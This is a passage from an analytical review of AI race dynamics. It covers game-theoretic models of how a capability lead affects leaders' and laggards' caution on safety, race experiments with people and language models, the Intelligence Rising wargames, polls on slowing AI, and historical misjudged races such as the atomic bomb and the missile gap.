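
Risk compensation means taking more risks because precautions have improved, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. It can occur in the same example. Suppose the capable and hostile laggard's attempt carries a 21 per cent risk of disaster instead of 11, and still has a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing. The laggard now waits, because the risk exceeds enmity times the chance of ending the race, which is 20 per cent. The overall disaster risk is then the 2.5 per cent that comes from the leader.

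Now suppose that researchers cut the risk of an attempt from 21 per cent to 19. The laggard decides to gamble, and the overall risk jumps to 25 per cent. Further cuts lower the overall risk, because the laggard is already gambling. At 11 per cent per attempt, for example, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent, though that is still six times what it was when the danger kept the laggard waiting.

Safety research is thus most likely to backfire when it makes a frightening technology just safe enough that states will deploy it. Very hostile states benefit from safety research sooner, because they would deploy their most powerful technology anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it reduces the risk substantially. They assume that states know how dangerous the technology is. A state that badly underestimates the danger is probably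 deploying the technology already, and in that case safety research can only reduce the risk.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

If a frustrated laggard is dangerous, the leader might do better to help it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't divert it to weapons. No outside party enforces the pact, so it lasts only while each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

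When the rewards of coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. This is plausibly because a laggard far behind can't credibly threaten to start racing again, so the leader has little reason to keep its promise. A laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. Sharing knowledge has an advantage over paying money because it keeps the laggard able to resume the race if the leader cheats. The pact also doesn't require perfect monitoring, according to *The IAEA Solution*.

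If this result carries over to AI, a very large compute lead makes the leader more secure but may harm safety by removing the leader's main reason to bargain.

### Pausing or racing

The game of Roussel and colleagues still offers a single choice, between a fully safe pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of losing control. Its outcome depends on the following quantities:

- Δ (delta) is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard.
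- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. It measures how much worse it is to lose the race safely than to win it, so it plays the part of enmity.
- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is low, a small lead is decisive.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap. With a gap of 0.2, the probability is 73 per cent at σ = 0.2 and 88 per cent at σ = 0.1. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of an extra 0.15 of capability.

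How bad must a loss of control be before a state prefers to pause, if its rival is pausing too? Let P be the state's chance of winning if it pauses and Q its chance if it races. Racing adds Q − P to its chance of winning, and a win is worth W more than a safe loss, so it gains W(Q − P). But in 15 per cent of the races that it wins, it loses control. It then forgoes a victory worth 1 and suffers C as well, which gives an expected cost of 0.15 × Q × (1 + C). Pausing is at least as good as racing if this cost is at least as large as the gain, which means

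C ≥ W(1 − P/Q)/0.15 − 1.

In the earlier example of bitter rivals (W = 1, a gap of 0.2 and σ = 0.1), racing alone would raise the leader's chance of winning only from 88 to 97 per cent. Its threshold is below zero, so it prefers to pause however small C is. Racing alone would raise the laggard's chance from 12 to 38 per cent, and it prefers to pause only if C is at least 3.6. A laggard gains more from racing because it has more room to improve. It also bears less of the danger, since it can lose control only in the races it wins.

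Each state has a second, higher threshold for pausing when its rival races, because the rival is then more likely to win. At the same gap, the leader pauses against a racing laggard if C is at least 1.4, while the laggard pauses against a racing leader only if C is at least 16.4.

The thresholds separate four situations. One is the trust dilemma, and another is subversion, in which only the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call the other two "preemption", where both states race, and "safe harmony", where both pause. The next table shows the values of C that lead to each outcome for bitter rivals at σ = 0.1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

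| Gap | Both race | Trust dilemma | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

A larger gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. At a gap of about 0.13, slightly less than the speed a state gains by racing, subversion replaces the trust dilemma. Subversion is bad for the leader but less dangerous than a race between the two. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard loses control in 15 per cent of its wins, which makes the overall disaster risk about 6 per cent. If both race, the overall risk is 15 per cent.

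More uncertainty makes the laggard more willing to pause, because corner-cutting changes its chances less. At a gap of 0.2, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the value of C at which it will pause from 3.6 to 1.6. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers the thresholds. Roussel and colleagues argue, partly from opinion polls, that people increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, but a government might still consider defeat worse.

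The table can also show how misjudging the gap affects the risk. Suppose C is 3 and the true gap is 0.2, so the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the laggard wrongly believes the gap is only 0.1, it is willing to pause as well, and the danger disappears. If instead the leader believes the gap is only 0.1 and expects the laggard to race, it races too, and the disaster risk rises from about 6 to 15 per cent. So it is safer here if the laggard thinks the gap is small and the leader thinks it is large, but a single public estimate of the compute gap can't produce both beliefs.

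Allowing only a full pause or a full race is a severe simplification. It excludes the option that advocates of a large American lead mostly have in mind, which is to spend a small part of the lead on extra testing while continuing to develop.

### Pacing along a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two profit-seeking firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). The paper followed public calls by heads of AI companies to pace frontier AI development. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

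A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than racing. The firms do not choose how much to invest in safety. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If it is above, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time that a disaster ends all their profits. The hazard either stays constant or grows with the distance above the threshold. During a pause, existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

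When a firm races, its capability grows, which raises its own profit at rate α (alpha) and lowers its rival's at rate β (beta). Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is greater than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g and their profits grow at g(α − β). The value of all future profits, relative to one year's current profit, is then

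1/[r − g(α − β)].

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard h works like an additional discount rate. The value of racing is

1/[r + h − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger than racing's, which means h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard varies, h is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

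One of the paper's examples is easier to interpret if one unit of time stands for ten years. Racing then adds 20 per cent a year to a firm's profits, a racing rival takes away 10 per cent a year, the discount rate is 30 per cent a year, and safety advances at half speed. Pacing beats joint racing if the effective hazard is at least 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 per cent a year.

| Effective hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can be an equilibrium |
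|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.35 | 4.00 | Racing |
| 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 3.13 | 4.00 | Pacing |

Both firms prefer to race when the hazard is below 5 per cent. They count only their own lost profits, so a hazard they accept could still be far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider losses would find it easier to pace.

When the hazard is between 5 and 10 per cent, the firms face something like a trust dilemma. Both would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. If both slow to half speed, each loses 10 percentage points of growth from its own progress and gets 5 back from its rival's slower progress, a net loss of 5. A firm that slows down alone loses the full 10, so against a rival that always races, it slows down only if the hazard is greater than 10 per cent. Above this cutoff, (1 − g)α, permanent racing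 by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, since the firms then give up less speed by pacing, but faster industry growth raises them. If racing together added 40 per cent a year to profits instead of 10, with safety still advancing at half speed, the firms would prefer to pace only if they put the hazard at 20 per cent a year or more. Companies whose revenue depends heavily on their next model may therefore race even if they take the danger seriously.

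### What the leader and the follower do

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. This does not by itself raise the hazard, which depends only on the more advanced firm. The leader may race for a while, but it eventually holds back. If it is above the threshold, it pauses until the threshold or the follower catches up. If it is on the threshold, it advances at the same rate as safety. When the two firms are level and on the threshold, they advance together at that rate. If safety is already too far behind, however, the leader races forever because waiting is not worthwhile.

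A leader that holds back gives up part of its lead in exchange for a safer future. The larger its lead, the longer the follower takes to catch up, and the later the benefits of joint pacing arrive. Meanwhile, the follower's progress eats into the leader's profits. In the example with a hazard of 9 per cent, constant above the threshold, the model's formulas give these results for a leader on the threshold:

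- If it is one year of full-speed development ahead, holding back is worth 3.70 and racing 3.45, so it holds back.
- If it is four years ahead, holding back is worth 3.39 and racing still 3.45, so it races forever.

The change comes at a lead of 2.9 years. With a hazard of 6 per cent, it comes at only five months. Above the upper cutoff of 10 per cent, the leader holds back regardless of its lead. So in the middle range a larger lead makes the leader less willing to pace, contrary to the expectation that a secure leader can be more cautious. This happens because the leader earns money from being ahead and loses it as the gap closes. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a lead is valuable only because it helps to win the race, so the leader gives up nothing by using all of it for safety.

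This result also depends on the leader trusting that the follower will stop racing once it has caught up. In the same example, if a leader one year ahead expects the follower to keep racing after catching up, holding back is worth only 3.40, and the leader prefers to race.

### Why hidden progress weakens pacing

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough only after some delay. In an extension of the model, capabilities become visible, and start to produce profits and danger, only after a fixed lag. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with the other pacing, and races forever if it discovers a breach. A longer lag lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts. With a lag of L years, the cheating firm gains (1 − g)L years of full-speed development, which it keeps even if the rival then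 races too.

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium, however short the lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag, because a firm would slow down even if its rival raced. Between the cutoffs, pacing can be an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag. In the example, the paper's formula gives a maximum of about six years at a hazard of 9 per cent and less than eleven months at 6 per cent. A delay of a few months between internal use and release would therefore matter mostly when the danger is only just large enough to justify pacing.

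Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by tracking internal progress. The contrast with the curse of information comes from how often firms choose. A firm that chooses only once can respond to a close rival only by cutting safety, whereas a firm that chooses repeatedly can use the same information to confirm that the rival is still holding back. Publishing capabilities should therefore be safer if competitors already have a reason to hold back and riskier if they are in a one-shot race.

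### Stopping for good

A pause that a firm can reverse at any time needs constant monitoring. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) instead studies two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop permanently. In the model, only further development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep using what they have built without risk.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. At some level of technology, the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the danger, even if the firm's rival stays where it is. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. No equilibrium goes beyond that level, and none ends before the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. Even so, with one set of the paper's illustrative parameters, the implied risk of disaster by the end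 of the race is between 44 and 78 per cent.

If news that a firm has stopped takes too long to arrive, a new equilibrium appears in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In another of the paper's examples, where the discount rate is 10 per cent if a unit of time is a year, this equilibrium requires an average delay of more than 15 years, so delay alone would hardly matter with these numbers.

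How quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped matters much more when a firm suspects that its rival might never stop, however irrational that would be. Stopping first is then risky, and each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

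If each firm in the same example thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that its rival is rational, the outcome depends on the average delay. With a delay of two years, one equilibrium is for both rational firms to stop at once. At 15 months, waiting for proof is too tempting, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At nine months, a firm is willing to stop first. Better monitoring can therefore make matters worse before it makes them better. So little trust is needed because the hazard in this example is extreme, making a disaster within a year more likely than not. A firm that saw less danger would need more trust or faster news.

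The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* start level, so a gap appears only when one of them stops. The paper assumes that a firm's proportional gain from going further stays the same or rises when its rival is more advanced. A firm whose rival stopped far behind therefore advances its technology no further than one whose rival stopped close behind.

### How a larger gap changes each side's caution

The models give different results for both the leader and the laggard, and each difference can be traced to an assumption. The table applies when competitors see the gap correctly, and its first two rows refer to races in which capabilities are public.

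| Model | Leader as the gap grows | Laggard as the gap grows | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More careful, up to full safety | Has no effect on the risk | The higher score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | More careful | Less careful at an enmity of 1, but can be more careful at 0.5 | Luck gives the laggard some chance of winning, so its safety matters |
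| Stafford and colleagues | Can wait or deploy a safer version, but may take more risks if the laggard gambles | Gambles if hostile and capable, waits if mildly hostile or weak | Knowledge makes technology of the same power safer, so a laggard can gain by waiting |
| Roussel and colleagues | Readier to pause | Less ready to pause | States can only pause or race, and a laggard bears the danger only when it wins |
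| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Less willing to pace at a middling hazard, unaffected when on the threshold at a high hazard | Races until it catches up, without adding to the hazard | A lead earns profits continuously, and only the more advanced firm creates danger |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Stops no later, and possibly earlier | Has already stopped | Stopping is permanent and removes the danger |

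Whether a compute lead makes the leader more willing to slow down depends mainly on what the lead is for. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest resembles the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model and can give up any part of its lead that it doesn't need. A company that sells access to its models resembles the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because its customers may leave as its rivals catch up. The same lead could therefore make the government more willing to slow down and the company less willing.

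In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a laggard can't cause a disaster with technology that is behind the frontier, so its haste threatens only the leader's profits. If a laggard could cause one, a policy that holds it back might make it more dangerous, unless it fell so far behind that it no longer thought a gamble worth the risk.

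## Laboratory games, wargames and surveys

The models differ on how a larger gap affects caution, so it would help to know what people do when they are ahead or behind. To test this directly, researchers could randomly tell some participants that a rival has three times their compute and others that it has about the same, then compare how much safety each group gives up. No such experiment appears to have been published, with either people or language models as players. In the closest studies, a lead arises during play and everyone can see it, so these studies can show how people behave when they have a lead, but not how they behave when they are wrong about one.

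### A race with a small prize

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, pairs of people recruited online acted as two companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Players also earned a few points per round, always 1.4 more for an Unsafe choice than for a Safe one.

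Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which made them lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

These rules give leaders and laggards very different incentives. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and gets 110.4 points, nearly twice as much, with a 10 per cent risk of a setback in the most dangerous version. For a leader who would win anyway, the same choice adds only 1.4 points, while the expected loss from a setback is about 11 points in that version.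 In the mildest version the expected loss is only about 1.2 points, so even a secure leader has no reason to be careful. A laggard who is sure to lose can't suffer a setback and still earns the extra 1.4 points. Unsafe choices by a laggard may therefore be a gamble on a comeback, or just a way to collect a little more after giving up.

Players also had no reason to fear their rival's carelessness, because a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in the models harms every competitor.

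The game adapts one that researchers had already studied in computer simulations, such as those in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022). The simulated developers in that paper were either always safe or always unsafe and could not react to falling behind, whereas the people in the experiment could change their behaviour in every round.

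### What players did when ahead or behind

The main analysis covered 338 people. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time on average when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more become more common. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) give the model's main predictions for Unsafe choices as 99, 98 and 2 per cent at maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent respectively. People responded far less to the risk than the model predicted.

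Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected a person's general taste for gambling to affect their choices. Neither prediction held. Their finding about falling behind came from a later search for other patterns, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

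The rival's last move had the clearest effect on players' choices. If a player had just chosen Safe and the two were about level, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had chosen Safe. Race position had a weaker effect, which depended on what both players did in the previous round. The next table combines the coefficients of the paper's fullest statistical model.

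| Choices in the previous round | Change in a player's odds of choosing Unsafe for each further step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 26% lower |
| Only the rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Only the player Unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | 23% higher |

Only the first row has a published significance test, and the result is barely significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant when the model omits the player's first choice of the race (p = 0.113). In a simpler model without these distinctions, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, if there is any association. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, therefore claims more than the data support.

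The experiment also didn't assign players their positions. The quickest way to get ahead was to choose Unsafe, so many of the leaders had been reckless from the start, while many of the laggards had been careful. Controlling for earlier choices only partly corrects this. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would have been a cleaner test.

Among pairs who have just played Safe, the leader is more careful and the laggard gambles, which fits two of the four expectations. Once both players have turned to Unsafe development, there is no sign that the leader becomes more careful. The experiment can't test whether players cut the most corners when they are nearly level, because its statistical model assumes that every step of the gap has the same effect and so would miss a peak there. It also can't test whether a player who is hopelessly behind gives up, because giving up and gambling both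 look like Unsafe choices.

Players could see exactly how careful their rival had been, whereas AI companies mostly see each other's speed. If people react more strongly to a rival's recklessness than to its lead, a rumour that a rival has stopped testing its models could lead a company to cut more corners than news of the rival's latest data centre would. This is speculation from a game with a £2 prize, but it is a reason for future experiments to vary beliefs about both a rival's lead and its recklessness.

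Older studies of contests address the question even less directly. The nearest earlier design that Fernández Domingos and Han mention is a laboratory patent race by Daniel Zizzo (2002), in which people competed repeatedly under uncertainty. Patent race experiments normally measure how much competitors invest, not how careful they are. The difference matters because a laggard that stops testing may cause harm, unlike one that stops investing. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) studied how weightlifters' risk-taking varies with interim rank, meaning their place partway through a contest. Fernández Domingos and Han cite this work as evidence that relative standing affects risk-taking. An advantage of the study is that weightlifters are professionals competing for something they care about, rather than volunteers playing for small sums. But they know their rank exactly, and a failed lift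 does not harm the other competitors. Experiments on tournaments also find more risk-taking when the winner takes a larger share of the rewards, which agrees with the models' prediction that more decisive races are more dangerous.

The volunteers in the race experiment had an average age of 28, and 44 per cent of them were South African. They decided alone, within two minutes, and did not have to justify their choices to anyone. An executive who delays a model has to explain the delay to investors and staff, and may know much more about the danger. The experiment isolates a simple reaction to a visible rival, and whether people in an organisation would react the same way remains an open question.

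### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game. In two-player races, the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people.

They also ran races with three to five players, in which some prompts described the executive in charge as more or less willing to take risks. These are GPT-5-nano's shares of Unsafe choices by position:

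| Executive's attitude to risk | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not described | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Risk-loving | 63% | 54% | 50% |

The model took more risks when it was behind if the prompt gave no description, but more when it was ahead if the prompt described a risk-loving executive. The description had a larger effect than position, changing the leader's share of Unsafe choices by up to 57 percentage points, while position never changed the share by more than 13. A slightly newer model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time in every position when the prompt gave no description.

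"Leader" includes players tied for first place, so every player counts as a leader in the first round. The category therefore mixes secure leaders with near-equals, and the models predict opposite behavior for these two groups. As with the human players, nobody assigned the positions.

It is also unclear how well language models follow the race. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. Its share of Unsafe choices varied between 0 and about 33 per cent depending on the story used to present the same game. Such a player may well have false beliefs about its lead, but the experiment did not control those beliefs. Pham and colleagues warn against treating the models as substitutes for people.

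### The Intelligence Rising wargames

Wargames give players more than two choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team takes up to two political actions and divides its research capacity among AI projects, openly or in secret. The most advanced projects lead to "radically transformative AI", with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice, and a dice roll also determines whether the final system is safe.

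When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, and a single unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some groups paused development earlier, and those games tended to end better.

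In "quite a few games", according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, which most of the models rule out. In one typical case, China and Tencent learned from public research or espionage that Alphabet was close, and launched a cyber operation against it. A false report of Alphabet's progress could presumably have set off the same attack. Players also fought over compute in most games. In about a third of the most recent ones, compute was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, where the military seized the factories that make advanced chips. Cutting the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and it increased mistrust.

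Cooperation usually came from governments. The Chinese state took over its companies, while the American government formed partnerships with its own. The two blocs agreed to slow down or build the technology jointly in only a few games. Facilitators then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. It also helped to promise that the losing country would keep its independence, which lowers enmity in the models' terms.

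It is hard to know how much of this came from the players. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions and co-wrote the paper. They drew their conclusions largely from memory, with a completed record for only 17 of the 43 games, so words like "usually" and "often" are not based on a systematic count. They deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. They also designed the game so that companies would outrun any government that failed to act early, so the slowness of governments partly reflects the rules. The finding that nationalisation is easier in China also partly reflects the rules, because American attempts had to pass extra checks.

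The refusal to delay deployment is harder to attribute to the facilitators, because they offered players that option. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation, since at least 39 of the games included players with expert knowledge of AI, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take AI risk very seriously. However, the game had a last turn and formal conditions for victory, so a team that waited at the end might give up its chance of winning and never see the benefit of waiting. Real companies expect to keep operating, so the game probably exaggerates the pressure they face to deploy.

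The players were also mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. They portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, but this is evidence only of how such people imagine Beijing behaves. Intelligence Rising does not isolate the effect of a lead, because resources, personalities and facilitators varied along with the size of the gap. It is more useful as a source of moves that the models omit, such as theft, sabotage and war.

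### Surveys on slowing AI

Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress, but the questions say little about racing. Roussel and colleagues cite several of them:

- In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans thought that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban on exactly these terms, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with it.
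- About 60 per cent supported the six-month pause that the institute had called for in March 2023.
- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.
- In a YouGov poll of 2023, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which Roussel and colleagues say corroborates the 64 per cent figure, was about danger rather than a ban and was taken more than two years earlier. The polls used four different questions, so they cannot establish the trend towards greater concern that Roussel and colleagues also see in them.

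As Roussel and colleagues describe them, none of these questions refers to China or specifies who else would stop. A respondent who wants superintelligence delayed may be imagining a worldwide ban, an American one, or neither in particular. The difference matters because opponents of a pause base their case on competition with China. A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It would be better to ask half the respondents whether the United States should pause and the other half whether it should pause even if China continues. A third version of the question could add that China is close behind, or far behind, in computing power. Roussel and colleagues cite no poll that makes any of these comparisons, so the 64 per cent can't be read as support for a unilateral slowdown.

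The expert survey they cite has the same gap. Among more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. These estimates don't show whether the same researchers would slow down while a competitor kept going.

The polls also don't measure what matters most in Roussel and colleagues' own model, which is how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good winning would be. A voter can fear extinction and still think that losing to China would be nearly as bad. Voters don't make the decision, either. Their views may limit what a government can do in public, but a president who receives a secret estimate of China's compute will act on information that no respondent had.

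## Historical races in which a rival's lead was misjudged

Governments have acted on mistaken estimates of their rivals. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany was ahead, and the United States later rushed to close a missile gap that did not exist. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about American biological weapons. These leaders had far more at stake than volunteers in a laboratory game. Their beliefs are fairly well documented, but it is much harder to find out whether those beliefs made anybody less careful.

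### The atomic bomb

The United States started its atomic bomb project out of fear of Germany. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and many physicists in the Allied countries, especially Jewish refugees from Europe, expected Hitler to exploit the discovery first. According to Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided against a comparable programme in June 1942, eight months after President Roosevelt approved the American one. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the German programme's leading physicist, also could not guarantee that a nuclear reaction wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

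American physicists had the same worry. At secret meetings in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans and destroy all complex life. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some of the worry lasted until the first test in July 1945, as Stafford and colleagues note. The project therefore did this safety work but went ahead before the doubt was gone. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that Teller urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests, although they cite no source. We can only guess whether a project that feared no rival would have waited longer.

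Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the project to illustrate their claim that more decisive races are more dangerous. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American planners to forecast when a bomb would be ready. Secrecy increased, and spending eventually reached 0.4 per cent of national output. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at the same time as confidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that safety spending fell relative to spending on the bomb itself, but their only evidence is the decision to go ahead with the test.

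The Allies discovered their mistake in late 1944, when captured papers showed that Germany had no bomb near completion. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left for this reason, but hardly anybody followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its bomb two months later. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging Roosevelt to act, said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues have him writing this to Roosevelt, but the remark comes from a *Newsweek* article of 1947, when Roosevelt had been dead for two years.)

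So caution did not return when the feared lead disappeared. But the continuing war with Japan gave the project a new purpose, so this is a poor test of what happens when a race turns out to be unnecessary. Some of the scientists did change their position, and in July 1945, 70 of them signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard. In it they asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender, and reminded him that they had built it as a defence against the Nazis. Their fear had helped to start the project, but by then they had little power to slow it down.

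Belfield suggests that the mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade. That is speculative, and starting the project may still have been reasonable. In 1941 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been terrible even if it was unlikely. The delay in discovering the mistake is harder to justify, since Germany gave up on building a bomb in 1942 and the Allies didn't know for more than two years.

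### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted that Soviet factories "were turning out missiles like sausages". Greg Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that Khrushchev later told his son the actual number of missiles wasn't so important, as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

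American intelligence agencies had watched the test flights but knew almost nothing about how many missiles the Soviet Union was building. In an internal review from 1968, the CIA (1970) concluded that its worst overestimate came in December 1957, when it thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready by mid-1960 to mid-1961. Later estimates were lower, but the agencies disagreed sharply. The next table shows how many operational ICBMs or launchers they thought the Soviet Union had or would have in 1961.

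| Date of estimate | Air Force | Main estimate | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | About 200 | Between the two | About 50 |
| June 1961 | At least 120 | 50 to 100 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | About 50 | 10 to 25 | Agreed with main estimate |

The figures for the first two dates come from Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA documents and essays. The last row comes from the *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. Bird and Bird, who both worked as CIA analysts, observe that the most exaggerated figures came from the Air Force, the service most likely to gain from them because it would receive the money for new missiles.

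The true number of Soviet ICBMs was lower still. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at RAND, later wrote that the Soviet Union had exactly four ICBMs at one site in 1961, while the United States had about 40. *Are you really in a race?* dates this finding to June 1961, but that month's estimate was still 50 to 100, and even the September estimate did not go as low as four. The CIA's review calls the September figure "somewhat high". Although the United States thought it was falling behind, Thielmann reports that it never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

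The mistake lasted four years because disproving a hidden missile force required photographs of every place where it might be. According to the CIA's review, analysts decided that the lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not prove there were none. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof came only from a satellite mission late that year, and until then Air Force generals could keep arguing for the worst case.

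The public debate made the misjudgment worse by comparing unlike numbers. Until January 1960, the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would build. Critics compared these figures with the number the United States planned to build.

### More missiles, and perhaps less safety

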